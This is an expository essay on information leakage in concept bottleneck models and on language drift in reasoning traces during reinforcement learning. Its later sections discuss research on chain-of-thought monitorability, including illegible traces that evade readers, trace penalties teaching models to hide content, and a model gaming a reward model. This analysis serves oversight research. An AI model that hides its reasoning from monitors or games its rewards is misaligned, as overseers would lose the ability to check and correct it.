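L_Y measures the error in the answer and L_C the error in concept j. The weight λ sets how much the concepts matter. At λ = 0 the training is ordinary end-to-end training, and as λ grows very large it approaches the sequential scheme. Koh and colleagues used λ = 1 for the knees and 0.01 for the birds. The small weight for the birds is partly offset by the number of terms in the sum, which is 112.

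| Training | Typical error in knee grade (scale 0–3) | Bird species correct |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 76.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 75.7% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 80.1% |
| End to end, no concept labels | 0.441 | 82.5% |
| End to end, concepts as an extra training target | 0.425 | 83.8% |

For the knees, the bottleneck did not worsen the predictions. Radiologists use those ten features to assign the grade, so the features contain most of the information needed to predict it. For the birds, fixing the meaning of the attributes lowered accuracy by 6 to 7 points, and joint training recovered about 4 of them. The last row is a stricter comparison, since that network also learned from the concept labels but did not have to base its answer on predicted concepts. The joint model is 3.7 points less accurate than that network, and the independent model is 7.8 points less accurate.

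The bottleneck models did better than the end-to-end network when the backgrounds changed between training and test. Koh and colleagues pasted each species onto one type of background for training and shuffled the backgrounds for the test. The end-to-end network identified 37% of the birds, and the three bottleneck models identified 50% to 52%. Many species share an attribute like black wings, so g is trained on that attribute against many backgrounds and is less likely to associate it with any one of them. The dataset is artificial, and a different change between training and test might not favour the bottleneck.

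A bottleneck also lets a person correct a concept and see how the answer changes. Replacing two of the ten predicted knee features with the radiologists' values lowered the error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. With all ten replaced, the independent model did best, because its f had learned from correct values. But when Koh and colleagues trained a joint model for the knees with λ = 0.01, giving it the correct concepts made its answers slightly worse, because its f had learned to rely on other information in those variables.

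### How a false concept can carry the answer

That something else is leakage, meaning information that reaches the answer through an intermediate representation but is not part of what the representation is supposed to mean. Ragkousis and Parbhoo (2024), in *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models*, measure it by comparing the probabilities that g gives the concepts, written ĉ, with yes-or-no values c. If c comes from rounding each probability to 0 or 1, the leakage is

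I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y|c) − H(y|ĉ, c)

H(y|c) is the uncertainty about the answer, in bits, for someone who knows only the rounded values. H(y|ĉ, c) is the uncertainty for someone who also knows the probabilities.

Suppose the task is to tell odd digits from even ones, with equal numbers of each. The only concept is "this is a four", and no image shows a four. The network gives the concept a probability of 0.02 for every odd digit and 0.08 for every even one. Both round to 0, so the rounded value gives no information about whether the digit is odd or even, and H(y|c) is one bit. The unrounded probabilities separate odd from even perfectly, so H(y|ĉ, c) is zero. The leakage is therefore one bit, which is enough to determine the answer.

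Raising λ does little to discourage this. The usual concept loss for an absent concept is −ln(1 − p). Giving the even digits a probability of 0.08 instead of 0.02 adds 0.063 to the concept loss for each of them, or 0.032 averaged over all the images. Predicting the answer with certainty instead of guessing reduces the other part of the loss by ln 2, or 0.69. The leak therefore lowers the total loss in joint training until λ exceeds about 22. A smaller difference between the two probabilities would add even less to the concept loss, and the leak would still work if f could detect the difference.

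Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, ran an experiment very similar to this example. They took images of handwritten digits, removed the fours and fives, and used "is a four" and "is a five" as the only concepts. They trained g first, without reference to odd and even, and then trained f on g's probabilities. The system got 69% of the test images right, against 50% for guessing. An accuracy of 69% requires at least 0.11 bits of information about the answer.

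The result is surprising because training did not reward g for encoding the answer. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues, 2021) had found extra information in jointly trained models, while independently and sequentially trained ones did about as well as a predictor given the correct concepts. Mahinpei and colleagues explain their result by the way the network's probability depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between fours and everything else, a distance that varies with the general shape of the digit. Training g without the task removes the reward for encoding the answer, but f can still use whatever information the probabilities happen to contain.

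### Whether yes-or-no concepts leak too

If leakage comes from small differences between probabilities, such as 0.02 and 0.08, rounding should remove it. Models that pass on only rounded values are called hard, and those that pass on probabilities are called soft. Published accounts disagree about whether hard models leak. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) states that, by definition, they cannot. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) states that they do, though less than soft models, and cites Mahinpei and colleagues. *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) also traces the claim of leakage in hard models to work from 2021.

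Mahinpei and colleagues support the claim with an experiment in an appendix, which used images of the digits 0, 1, 6 and 7. They invented meaningless concepts by drawing random planes through the space of possible images. Each concept recorded which side of its plane an image was on. With one concept, a network classified the digits as odd or even with 56% accuracy using yes-or-no values and 59% using probabilities. With 100 concepts, accuracy rose to 78% using yes-or-no values and 92% using probabilities. A network given the full images reached 99%.

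A hundred yes-or-no values can reveal a lot about an image even when none of them means anything to a person. Whether that counts as leakage depends on the definition. If c in the formula is the rounded prediction, a hard model passes on only c, so the leakage is zero whatever the concepts are. Makonnen and colleagues instead use c for the correct labels, which means a hard model can leak through its mistakes. Suppose the network wrongly predicts a four in 10% of the even digits and never in the odd ones. The correct label is always 0, but the rounded prediction carries about 0.05 bits of information about the answer.

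The appendix doesn't make clear whether its yes-or-no values are correct labels or rounded predictions. If they are correct labels, the appendix shows only that meaningless properties can be informative, which isn't leakage under either definition. The 2022 study *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* tested rounding on artificial data whose concepts carried no information about the answer. Accuracy was high with probabilities and fell to about 50% with rounded values, as expected if rounding stops the leak.

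Making the steps discrete limits how much information can leak through them but does not fix what the symbols mean. The 112 bird attributes could carry 112 bits, far more than the eight or fewer needed to name one of 200 species. If a developer rounded the attributes but still trained both networks jointly, for instance with a straight-through estimator, training would favour wrong attribute values whenever they helped identify the species. Hard models mostly avoid this because their developers train g without the answers.

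### Leakage that accuracy does not reveal

A model that leaks can predict both its concepts and its answers correctly, so the leakage does not show in either score. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Barbiero and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a model that encodes a basketball team's name in the concept "young" because the name helps it classify a person as male.

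Parisini and colleagues measured the extra information separately for each concept i:

score_i = max(0, [I(ĉ_i; y) − I(c_i; y)] / H(y))

Here c_i is the correct label. In the example with 0.02 and 0.08, the score is 1, the highest possible. A second score measures how much each predicted concept reveals about the others beyond what the correct labels would.

Parisini and colleagues' clearest comparison used images of simple three-dimensional shapes. Two jointly trained models, with λ = 0.1 and λ = 0.01, both predicted all concepts and all answers correctly. They then gave each model's f the correct concepts. The model with λ = 0.1 did as well as a predictor trained on correct concepts, while the model with λ = 0.01 was 67 percentage points less accurate. Across eight datasets, the concept-by-concept score correlated with this kind of drop in accuracy at 0.49 to 0.84. The correlation was lowest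 for photographs of skin lesions, so the score is a less reliable guide on realistic medical data than on toy problems.

Both 2025 studies found less leakage at higher λ. Makonnen and colleagues used only artificial data, and their estimates depended on the classifier used to measure the remaining uncertainty. With one kind of classifier, some estimates were negative, which is impossible for real information. Parisini and colleagues also used real images and found that leakage never fell to zero. When λ was above about 10, models often learned the main task badly or leaked more. Both findings fit the calculation above, in which a small leak is barely penalized.

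Leakage also increased when the concepts left out information needed for the answer. Parisini and colleagues removed a substantial share of the concepts from five datasets and found more leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons. In their medical example, a model recommends cancer treatment from features of a local biopsy, but the right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread. No biopsy feature represents spread, so the model may learn to encode it in a feature such as tumour grade. A doctor who corrects the grade would then unknowingly change the model's information about spread as well.

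A toy problem by Mahinpei and colleagues shows the size of the effect. Three independent quantities are each positive half the time, and the answer is yes if at least two are positive. The model has concepts for only two of them. When those two agree, they determine the answer, and when they differ, the answer depends on the third. The two concepts alone therefore allow at most 75% accuracy. A jointly trained model exceeded 90%, so it must have passed on information about the third quantity. Adding a spare, unlabelled variable didn't reliably help, because training often failed to encode the missing quantity in it.

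### What the remedies cost

Rounding the concepts is the simplest remedy, but it also discards genuine uncertainty. If a bird's beak is blurred, a probability of 0.55 lets f rely more on other attributes, while rounding it to 1 makes the beak seem as certain as in a clear photograph. The leakage formula doesn't distinguish this uncertainty from a hidden code, since both are information in ĉ that c lacks. One way to keep the uncertainty is to run g several times with random units switched off and round the result each time. In *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models*, this improved accuracy on two artificial datasets with ambiguous concepts, and accuracy was still about 50% where the concepts were uninformative.

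A larger set of concepts removes one reason for leakage, but someone has to choose and label the additions. That work may still be worthwhile in medicine. On the knee X-rays, the sequential model needed only about a quarter of the training images to match the end-to-end network, which offset some of the labeling work. Language models can now propose concepts with little human effort. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) notes that systems built this way still tend to be less accurate than networks without a bottleneck, which suggests that the proposed concepts miss something. Adding concepts can also increase leakage if the model passes on probabilities. With random concepts, the advantage of probabilities over yes-or-no values grew from 3 points for one concept to 14 for a hundred.

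Ragkousis and Parbhoo allow leakage only where the concepts cannot separate the cases any further. They first train a decision tree on the correct yes-or-no concepts. At each end point of the tree, they then check whether the concept probabilities can separate the remaining cases, and extend the tree only where this is possible. A reader can see which answers rest on the concepts alone and which also depend on a rule such as "the probability of this concept is above 0.8", though such a rule may not be meaningful.

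Another approach is to open a side channel, which is an extra set of variables z that runs from the input to f and has no assigned meaning. Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, write the prediction as

p(y|x) = Σ_{c,z} p(c|x) p(z|x) p(y|c,z)

To switch the channel off, they replace p(z|x) with a distribution p(z) that is the same for every input. They measure interpretability as the share of inputs for which the answer stays the same after this replacement. During training, they also penalize any difference between the predictions made with the channel on and off. They vary the weight of this penalty to trace a curve of accuracy against independence from the side channel.

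Without the penalty, the models relied heavily on the side channel even when the concepts contained all the information they needed, as in a task of adding two handwritten digits where the concepts were the digits' identities. With the penalty, models whose f was a neural network kept high accuracy and stopped using the channel. For models with a simple linear f, there was a trade-off between accuracy and independence from the channel. A linear f can only add up weighted concepts, so it can't compute, for example, whether exactly one of two concepts is true, and the side channel has to supply such combinations. Making f easier to read can therefore make the whole system harder to understand, because part of the computation moves into the side channel.

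The other task was to judge photographs of faces from attributes such as grey hair, which don't fully determine the answer. The most accurate linear model scored 84.94% without the penalty and 84.75% with it, and the penalty shifted much of its weight from the side channel to the named attributes. Since these are the most accurate models of each kind, the small difference doesn't show how much accuracy would be lost by removing the channel entirely. The measure also needs a large test set. A score of 60% on 1,000 images has a margin of about 4.3 points under the inequality that Debot and Marra use, not the 2 points they give in their example.

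Espinosa Zarlenga argues that leakage doesn't always need to be fixed. Real sets of concepts are nearly always incomplete, so a model without leakage or a side channel will be less accurate, and its concepts still won't account for everything that determines the answer. He proposes accepting leakage as long as the model answers well when a person supplies the correct concepts, and training directly for that. This requirement would have ruled out the shape model that lost 67 points.

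Parisini and colleagues point out that a model can respond well to corrections and still leak. For example, concept embedding models, which represent each concept by a vector instead of one number, stayed about as accurate on the bird photographs after their developers removed up to 90% of the concepts. The remaining vectors must have carried much of the missing information. Such a model may be suitable for taking hints from a user but not for explaining why it chose an answer.

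### Modules that do not do what their names say

Neural module networks apply the same idea to whole procedures. Jacob Andreas and colleagues introduced them in 2016 to answer questions about images. They turn a question into a small program and run it with learned modules. For "Are there two black dogs?", one module finds dogs, another keeps the black ones, a third counts them, and a fourth compares the count with two. The program is discrete and easy to read, but the modules usually learn only from whether the final answer is right.

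In *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks* (2020), Subramanian and colleagues tested whether modules perform the operations they are named for. They compared each module's output with what people said it should be, using questions about pairs of photographs and about written passages. When the networks were trained only on answers, the modules' outputs often differed from the expected ones even though the networks answered well. For instance, the module for finding dogs might mark the wrong regions, and a later module could still turn them into the right count. Someone who read the program would then know the plan but misunderstand how the system carried it out.

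Giving the modules some examples of correct intermediate outputs made them much more faithful, with little loss of accuracy. The design of the modules mattered too. If the counting module can do the whole task, training puts little pressure on the dog finder to find dogs. Limiting the counting module to adding up its inputs leaves that work to the dog finder. Debot and Marra found the reverse with side channels, where a weak final stage pushed work into uninterpretable variables. A weak final stage helps only when the earlier variables can supply what it needs without changing their meaning.

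### Perception and planning in automated driving

A traditional automated driving system has a similar division. A perception module turns camera images and other sensor data into a list of objects with positions, sizes and speeds, and a planning module chooses a path from that list. Engineers can build the two separately, check the list against labelled recordings, and see which module caused a mistake. But if the list has no category for balls, the planner can't slow down when one rolls out between parked cars and a child may be following it.

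Joint training uses errors in the planned path to adjust what the perception module passes on. The module can then learn to report the ball, but it can also learn to distort what it reports. For example, it might place every pedestrian half a metre too close to the road to compensate for a planner that brakes too late. The car would drive better, but the list would mislead any other planner that used it and any investigator who read it after a crash.

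Many designs combine the two approaches. In *Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving*, Hu and colleagues (2023) connected modules for tracking, mapping, prediction and planning with learned vectors, so that training could adjust them all together. Each module also had its own labelled targets, much like the concepts in a joint bottleneck, and training began with the perception modules. Hu and colleagues reported that the system planned better with the intermediate tasks than without them. As with the birds, labels for the intermediate steps helped even though the system didn't have to pass all its information through them.

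That evidence is weaker than it seems, because the test compared planned paths with recorded paths of human drivers. Zhiqi Li and colleagues (2024), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, found that planners could score well on the same recordings by relying mainly on the car's own speed and motion. Such a test therefore provides little evidence of whether perception and planning work well together, however they were trained. A better test would let the system drive in simulation, where its mistakes affect what happens next.

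### When a fixed interface costs nothing

Let Ĉ be the values that one part of a system passes to the next. If the system computes Ĉ from the input X alone, the information that the input contains about the answer Y splits into two parts:

I(Y; X) = I(Y; Ĉ) + I(Y; X | Ĉ)

The last term is the information lost at the interface. If it is zero, fixing the meaning of Ĉ need not reduce accuracy, provided the next part can work out the answer from what it receives. Espinosa Zarlenga states the same condition for the correct concepts, as I(Y; X | C) ≈ 0. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) observes that this condition usually does not hold in practice.

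The bird example shows why the condition has to hold for the values the system actually passes on. Parisini and colleagues found that a predictor given the correct attributes could identify every species, so the attributes are complete. Yet the independent model of Koh and colleagues got 24% of the species wrong. It predicted 3.4% of the attributes incorrectly, about four per photograph, and a few mistakes can be enough to suggest a different species. A more accurate g would reduce the species errors without changing the interface.

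A builder can find where performance is lost by training several versions of f on correct concepts, as Parisini and colleagues recommend. If even a flexible f does worse than an end-to-end network, the concepts probably lack information the task needs. If a flexible f succeeds and a linear one fails, the problem is the linear f. If both succeed but the complete system does not, the likely cause is errors in the predicted concepts.

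Adding a fourth field to the travel form, for time spent at rest, would let the model solve the car problem without misusing the other fields, but the next problem might involve a detour or a change of speed. English already has words for all of these, so a model that writes its steps in English never has to misuse one word because another is missing, although training on answers alone can still make its words drift from their usual meanings.

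## Keeping written reasoning readable during reinforcement learning

Language drift is the movement of a model's traces away from normal human usage during training. For example, a model can misuse a word even when English has the right one. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, illustrate this with a trace from a small Llama model trained by reinforcement learning. The model was answering a GSM8K question in which John adopts a dog and takes it to a groomer, who charges $100 less a 30% discount. It wrote that the total cost of the dog was $100, took off $30, and wrote that the dog cost $70 after the discount. It then gave $70 as the cost of the grooming. The answer is right and the sentences are grammatical, but the question doesn't include the price of the dog.

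### What a reward for the answer leaves free

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses an outcome reward, which depends on an automatic check of the final answer, whereas a process reward scores individual steps. A model would earn the same outcome reward if it swapped the words "dog" and "grooming" in every trace and interpreted each as the other, or if it added 10 to every number in the car problem. The outcome reward therefore gives the model no incentive to use English rather than a private version of it.

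Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) point out in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that earlier training methods didn't leave this gap, because they trained models almost entirely on text that people had written or rated. With outcome rewards, traces stay in English mostly because the model learned to write that way in earlier training. This tendency is strong, since a new usage only works if the model learns to write it and read it at the same time.

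### How Sullivan and Koller define drift

Sullivan and Koller compare a model with P, the distribution of traces and answers that human writers would produce. Nobody knows P, but the proofs only need it to exist. The drift of a model π is

LD(π) = E_x [ Σ_{z,y} P(z,y|x) ln( P(z,y|x) / π(z,y|x) ) ]

The sum inside the brackets is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from P to π, and E_x averages it over questions. It is large when people often write something that the model hardly ever writes. Because the average is over what people write, the measure is much less sensitive to strange text that the model adds. Four imaginary models show the difference:

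| What the model writes | Drift |
|---|---|
| The same as people, in the same proportions | 0 |
| The same as people half the time, otherwise gibberish | 0.69 |
| The same as people 1% of the time, otherwise gibberish | 4.6 |
| Always the same clear, correct solution | Infinite |

The last model has infinite drift because it never produces anything else that people write. Drift in this sense is therefore a poor guide to whether anyone can read a trace, which matters for all three theorems.

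### What the first two theorems prove

Under Theorem 1, the drift of a model trained on outcome rewards has no upper bound, whatever the starting model and the task. A training run here is any sequence of models whose expected reward never falls. The proof constructs a model that always writes the trace people are least likely to write, followed by the right answer, and mixes it with the starting model, giving the constructed model a weight of n/(n + 1). As n grows, the reward rises and the probability of every ordinary trace shrinks towards zero. If the starting model writes much as people do, the drift is about ln(n + 1), or 2.3 for n = 9 and 6.9 for n = 999.

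This proves that the reward permits unlimited drift, but not that training produces it. Real training only reinforces traces that the model samples, so it can't jump to one that the model would never write. The constructed model also answers correctly after a trace that contributes nothing to the answer, which a transformer can't do on tasks that need intermediate steps. Sullivan and Koller similarly concede that reinforcement learning allows drift without causing it, citing work by Shenfeld and colleagues suggesting that reinforcement learning tends to find solutions close to the starting model.

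In Theorem 2, a supervised fine-tuning run is any sequence of models whose average error on the example traces never rises. Drift in such a run has a finite upper bound because the distance from human usage to the examples is fixed, and the distance from the examples to the model starts finite and can't grow on average.

The bound is finite but can be enormous, because it includes the largest ratio, over all possible traces, between how often people write a trace and how often it occurs in the source of the examples. If people write some solution once in a thousand attempts and the source produces it once in a billion, that largest ratio is at least a million. The theorem also doesn't require readable examples. A model that perfectly copied a source of 99% gibberish and 1% human writing would have a drift of only 4.6. In practice, fine-tuning keeps traces readable because developers choose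 readable examples.

### Whether better answers require stranger traces

Theorem 3 has the most serious implications, because it shows that loosening any limit on drift allows a higher expected reward. The model with the highest possible reward always gives the answer most likely to be correct. People sometimes give other answers, which this model never writes, so its drift is infinite. Mixing a little of this model into the best model within some limit raises the reward. The mixture must therefore lie outside the limit, or the original model wouldn't have been the best within it.

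Sullivan and Koller suggest that developers therefore can't make traces easier to monitor without harming performance on the hardest tasks. The theorem doesn't support this, because its measure of drift includes the answers as well as the traces. Suppose people get the car problem right 80% of the time, whichever trace they write, because they sometimes miscopy the result. A model writes exactly the same traces in the same proportions but miscopies less often:

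| Model's accuracy | Drift |
|---|---|
| 80% | 0 |
| 98% | 0.30 |
| 99.8% | 0.74 |
| 99.98% | 1.20 |

All the drift comes from better answers. The theorem implies that loosening the limit raises the reward, but it gives no rate, so the gain can be small. In the table, loosening the limit from 0.74 to 1.20 raises the reward by only 0.18 percentage points.

Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the answers alone can account for the drift, but they argue that it still counts. On a task that people usually fail, most human traces lead to wrong answers, so a model that wrote those traces and then answered correctly would have to be using the words in some other sense. This argument is good for a model that keeps the failed traces, but a model could instead learn to write the traces of the few people who succeed. If one person in a hundred solves a problem, a model that solves it the way that person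 does 99% of the time has a drift of 4.5, almost the same as the model in the first table that writes gibberish 99% of the time.

If the drift measure covered only the traces, Theorem 3 would be false under its own assumptions. A model could have zero drift and the highest reward by writing traces exactly as people do and always answering correctly. No real network could do that on a hard task, because it would have to get the answer from somewhere other than the trace. Experiments are therefore needed to measure how much reward a model loses by staying readable. Sullivan and Koller plan to run one on this theorem but haven't yet.

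### Three small models and one set of problems

Their experiment instead tests whether reinforcement learning produces more drift than fine-tuning. They used three base models, trained only to continue text: Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, with about 1 billion parameters each, and Qwen2.5, with 1.5 billion. In separate runs, they trained each model on GSM8K by reinforcement learning, with a variant of the group-relative method, and by fine-tuning it to reproduce the dataset's written solutions. They used five random seeds for each combination of model and method, for a total of 30 runs.

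Since P is unknown, Sullivan and Koller measured legibility instead. They cut each trace off at ten points, from 0% to 90% of its length, and asked three other small language models to guess the final answer from the part before the cut, without seeing the question. A guess counted as correct if it matched the trace's own final answer, even if that answer was wrong. They plotted the difference in accuracy between the two training methods against the cut-off point and used the area under the curve to summarise the result. A negative area means that the traces from reinforcement learning were harder to follow.

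| Model | Correct before training | After reinforcement learning | After fine-tuning | Legibility difference, outside readers | Legibility difference, sibling runs as readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 8% | 23% | 32% | −0.24 | −0.17 |
| Gemma | 3% | 12% | 24% | −0.17 | −0.09 |
| Qwen | 61% | 79% | 63% | 0.02 | 0.56 |

The differences are areas, so −0.24 doesn't mean the readers guessed 24% fewer answers. Comparing runs with similar accuracy gave nearly the same results for outside readers: −0.28, −0.18 and 0.01.

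Qwen probably differed because it had less to learn. After answering a question, the untrained models invented further questions and answered those too. The scoring program read only the last answer, which was correct for Qwen 20% of the time. In another 41% of cases, Qwen's first answer was correct but it kept going. About two-thirds of its improvement under reinforcement learning could therefore come from learning to stop. Llama and Gemma rarely gave a correct answer at any point, so they had to find new ways of solving the problems. Sullivan and Koller propose that drift is a side effect of this discovery, since nothing requires the new behaviour to use ordinary wording.

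The hypothesis is plausible, but only one of the three models covers the case where the task isn't new. Qwen is also larger, had different training data and was much better at arithmetic from the start. A stronger test would be to train the same model on one task it can nearly do and another it can't.

Scores on the legibility test also depend on a trace's layout. A guess is easier if the last calculation comes early and the rest of the trace repeats it, so a change in layout could look like drift. The scores do seem to measure more than copying, judging by a related test in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) of how well weaker models can continue a trace. Weaker models did better with traces from models whose traces are generally easy to continue, even when the trace itself led to a wrong answer.

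The sample traces that Sullivan and Koller print show mild drift at most. To find two fewer than 25, the Llama model trained by reinforcement learning wrote "2 - 25 = 23". This may just be a weak model's mistake rather than a private use of the minus sign, since a fine-tuned Gemma model wrote "10 - 15 = 5". A more suspicious trace answers a problem in which Lily made 50 friends, Amy made 20 more than Lily, and the question is how many they have together. The Gemma model trained by reinforcement learning correctly gave Amy 70, then wrongly gave Lily 50 + 50 = 100, and added 20 to get the correct total of 120.

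### Why separate runs drift apart

In the last column of the table, the readers are the other four runs of the same model trained by the same method. For Llama and Gemma, runs trained by reinforcement learning were worse at following each other's traces than fine-tuned runs. Fine-tuned runs all copy the same solutions, but an outcome reward sets no common target for wording. Two phrases that work equally well earn the same credit on average, but in any one batch one of them will happen to appear in more of the successful attempts. The model then uses that phrase more often, while a run with a different seed can come to use the other.

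Sullivan and Koller conclude that each run drifted in its own direction, so a model may be unable to monitor another even if both were trained on the same data. Their numbers are only partial evidence for this, because outside readers also found these traces harder to follow, and the sibling runs may have struggled for the same reason. A more informative test would compare how well each run reads its own traces with how well its siblings read them. For Qwen, which hardly drifted, the sibling runs trained by reinforcement learning understood each other better than the fine-tuned ones did.

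### Illegible passages in larger models

Larger models have produced much stranger text than this. Sullivan and Koller reproduce part of a trace from OpenAI's GPT-5 that the evaluation organisation METR found. The excerpt consists of fragments such as "Ear illusions" and stray quotation marks, followed by "Now final code steps". They report that Jose (2025), in *Reasoning models sometimes output illegible chains of thought*, found similar passages inside otherwise sensible traces from several leading models. When Jose removed the illegible passages, performance fell considerably.

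Sullivan and Koller take this as a sign that the passages mean something to the model. That may be right, but a trace with parts removed is also unfamiliar text, which could itself cause mistakes, as with the shuffled strings of learned symbols. The passages could also help the way filler dots do. Replacing each passage with equally strange text from a different problem would help separate these explanations. If accuracy didn't drop, the particular words wouldn't matter.

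It is also hard to measure how common such passages are. *CLORE* (2026) averages three commercial language models' estimates of the percentage of a mathematical trace that is illegible or irrelevant to the task. This average counts digressions in perfect English along with corrupted text, so a high percentage doesn't necessarily mean that the model's language has drifted.

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* finds that reinforcement learning at current scales does not meaningfully harm the ability to oversee a model through its reasoning traces. In another OpenAI report, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) expect such monitoring to become harder as models improve.

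### Two rewards for staying in one language

Mixing languages is the easiest kind of drift to detect, and two companies have described rewards against it. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with rewards only for correct answers and the required format. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), its accuracy on the 2024 AIME competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but its traces were hard to read and sometimes combined English and Chinese. For the next model, R1, DeepSeek added a language-consistency reward:

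reward = words in the target language / all words in the trace

The French company Mistral used a different rule for its first reasoning models, described in *Magistral* (2025). It removed formulas and program code from the question, the trace and the answer, then used a classifier to identify the language of each. An attempt earned an extra 0.1 in reward if all three languages matched.

| | DeepSeek-R1 | Magistral |
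|---|---|---|
| Size of the language reward | Between 0 and 1 | 0 or 0.1, compared with 0.9 for a correct answer |
| Change to the questions | None described for this purpose | 10% translated from English into six other languages |
| Effect on language | Stable, whereas it worsened steadily without the reward | Follows the user's language with little mixing |
| Effect on performance | About the same in mathematics, slightly worse in coding | Maintained on reasoning tasks, according to Mistral |

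DeepSeek trained a 7-billion-parameter model with and without the language reward and found that the reward caused a slight drop in accuracy on only one of two benchmarks. Mistral's claim that performance held up is compatible with a drop of that size. Neither result shows that a language reward always reduces accuracy, or that it never does.

How each company converts rewards into advantages, the credit assigned to each attempt, could also affect how much accuracy the language reward sacrifices. DeepSeek divides each advantage by the standard deviation of rewards within the group of attempts at a problem, so on problems the model already solves, a small difference in language can count as much as a wrong answer. Suppose four attempts at an easy problem are all correct, but two are entirely in English and two contain 2% Chinese words. The language rewards are 1, 1, 0.98 and 0.98, and the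 advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1, the same as if two of the answers had been wrong. Mistral divides by the standard deviation across a larger batch, so a difference of 0.1 in the language reward counts for less than a wrong answer.

A language reward doesn't prevent the drift in the dog example, because every word of that trace is English and so receives the full reward. "Ear illusions" would too. Mixing languages doesn't necessarily change what words mean. Mistral found its mixed traces coherent, and Sullivan and Koller note that bilingual people also switch languages in mid-sentence. They nevertheless cite DeepSeek's loss of performance as consistent with Theorem 3. That loss shows that controlling the choice of language can slightly reduce performance, which is different from the loss caused by making words keep their meanings.

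Readers of less common languages may benefit less from these rewards. *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) used mathematics problems in eight languages to test a 7-billion-parameter model trained on R1's outputs. The model's traces stayed in the language of the question in English and Chinese, but not reliably in Arabic, Bengali, French, Swahili or Telugu. Mistral, by contrast, observed traces in languages not among its translations.

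### Remedies and their costs

Language rewards are one of several ways to keep traces readable during reinforcement learning. Each holds something different in place.

| Remedy | What it holds in place | Main known cost | What can still change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting from readable traces | The model's habits at the start | Collecting and correcting the traces | Any habit, as training continues |
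| Penalty on distance from the starting model | How likely the text is for that model | Running a second model, and slower learning | Meanings of ordinary phrases |
| Language reward | The language the words come from | Slightly worse coding in one test | Meanings and style |
| Process rewards | Each step, as far as the grader can judge it | A reliable grader, which is hard to build | Whatever the grader misses |
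| Graders that don't see the trace | Nothing directly | No chance to correct bad reasoning | Everything an outcome reward leaves free |

DeepSeek began R1's training with thousands of traces in a conversational style. Some came from R1-Zero, and *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) notes that human annotators corrected these after careful filtering. Creating all the fine-tuning data for R1 took about 5,000 of the 147,000 hours of processor time used for R1-Zero and R1 together, not counting the annotators' work. Starting with these traces may also have limited what R1 could discover. DeepSeek had left this stage out of R1-Zero because it suspected that human patterns of reasoning would have that effect.

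Training a model on readable traces first doesn't by itself keep its reasoning readable during reinforcement learning. The 7-billion-parameter model in DeepSeek's test first learned from the same traces as R1, but without the language reward it mixed languages more and more as training went on.

### A penalty on distance from the starting model

With the group-relative method's usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, training tries to maximise

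E[R] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where R is the reward, π_ref is the reference model (usually the starting model) and β sets the strength of the penalty. The divergence here runs in the opposite direction from Sullivan and Koller's measure. It averages over what the trained model writes, so it becomes very large if the model writes text that the reference model considers nearly impossible. This makes it more suitable for preventing gibberish.

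The model that maximises this expression exactly is

π(z,y|x) ∝ π_ref(z,y|x) exp(R/β)

If two attempts earn the same reward, they have the same exponential factor, so their relative frequency doesn't change. Suppose the reference model writes a correct solution about "the cost of the grooming" nine times as often as an equally successful one about "the cost of the dog". The ideal model keeps that ratio, however small β is. So the unlimited drift without any gain in accuracy described in Theorem 1 cannot occur at this optimum.

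The penalty does not keep traces readable when strange ones earn more reward. DeepSeek used β = 0.001, so a reward of 1 multiplies an attempt's probability by e^1000, enough to overcome almost any preference for ordinary language. DeepSeek also replaced the reference model with the latest version of the trained model every 400 steps, and R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, or 26 such intervals. Each new reference model includes the drift so far, so the penalty limits how fast the language can change but not how far.

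A fixed reference model and a larger β would limit changes in the model's language more, but they would also limit every other change, including new ways to solve problems. Mistral dropped the penalty because its models moved far from the reference anyway, and it didn't think the penalty was worth the computing power to run a second model.

### Grading the steps, or hiding them from graders

Process rewards come closest to keeping the meanings of words fixed, because the grader reads each step in its ordinary sense. In the four attempts at the car problem, a process reward could penalize the false claim about the average speed and still reward the right equation in the attempt that failed because of a later slip. In the dog example, it could penalize the sentence that gives the dog a price.

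It is hard to find a grader that a model can't learn to exploit during training. DeepSeek avoided neural reward models for R1's reasoning tasks, whether they scored outcomes or steps, because it had seen models learn to satisfy the grader instead of doing the task well. In one case it documents, the reward from a helpfulness reward model kept rising while performance on programming contests fell. DeepSeek limited the damage by using such rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final training stage.

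A second reason for caution, according to Korbak and colleagues, is that penalising unwanted content in a trace can teach a model to hide that content without changing its behaviour. They also think rewarding good steps could make models reason more safely. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, takes a similar position in its *Issue Brief* (2026). It recommends that developers avoid training traces to "look nice", but accepts that process rewards may prove worth some loss of monitorability.

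Developers can avoid this pressure by showing graders only the final answer. When DeepSeek trained R1 for helpfulness, it scored only the summary that follows the reasoning trace, to interfere less with the reasoning. For harmlessness, it scored both the trace and the summary.

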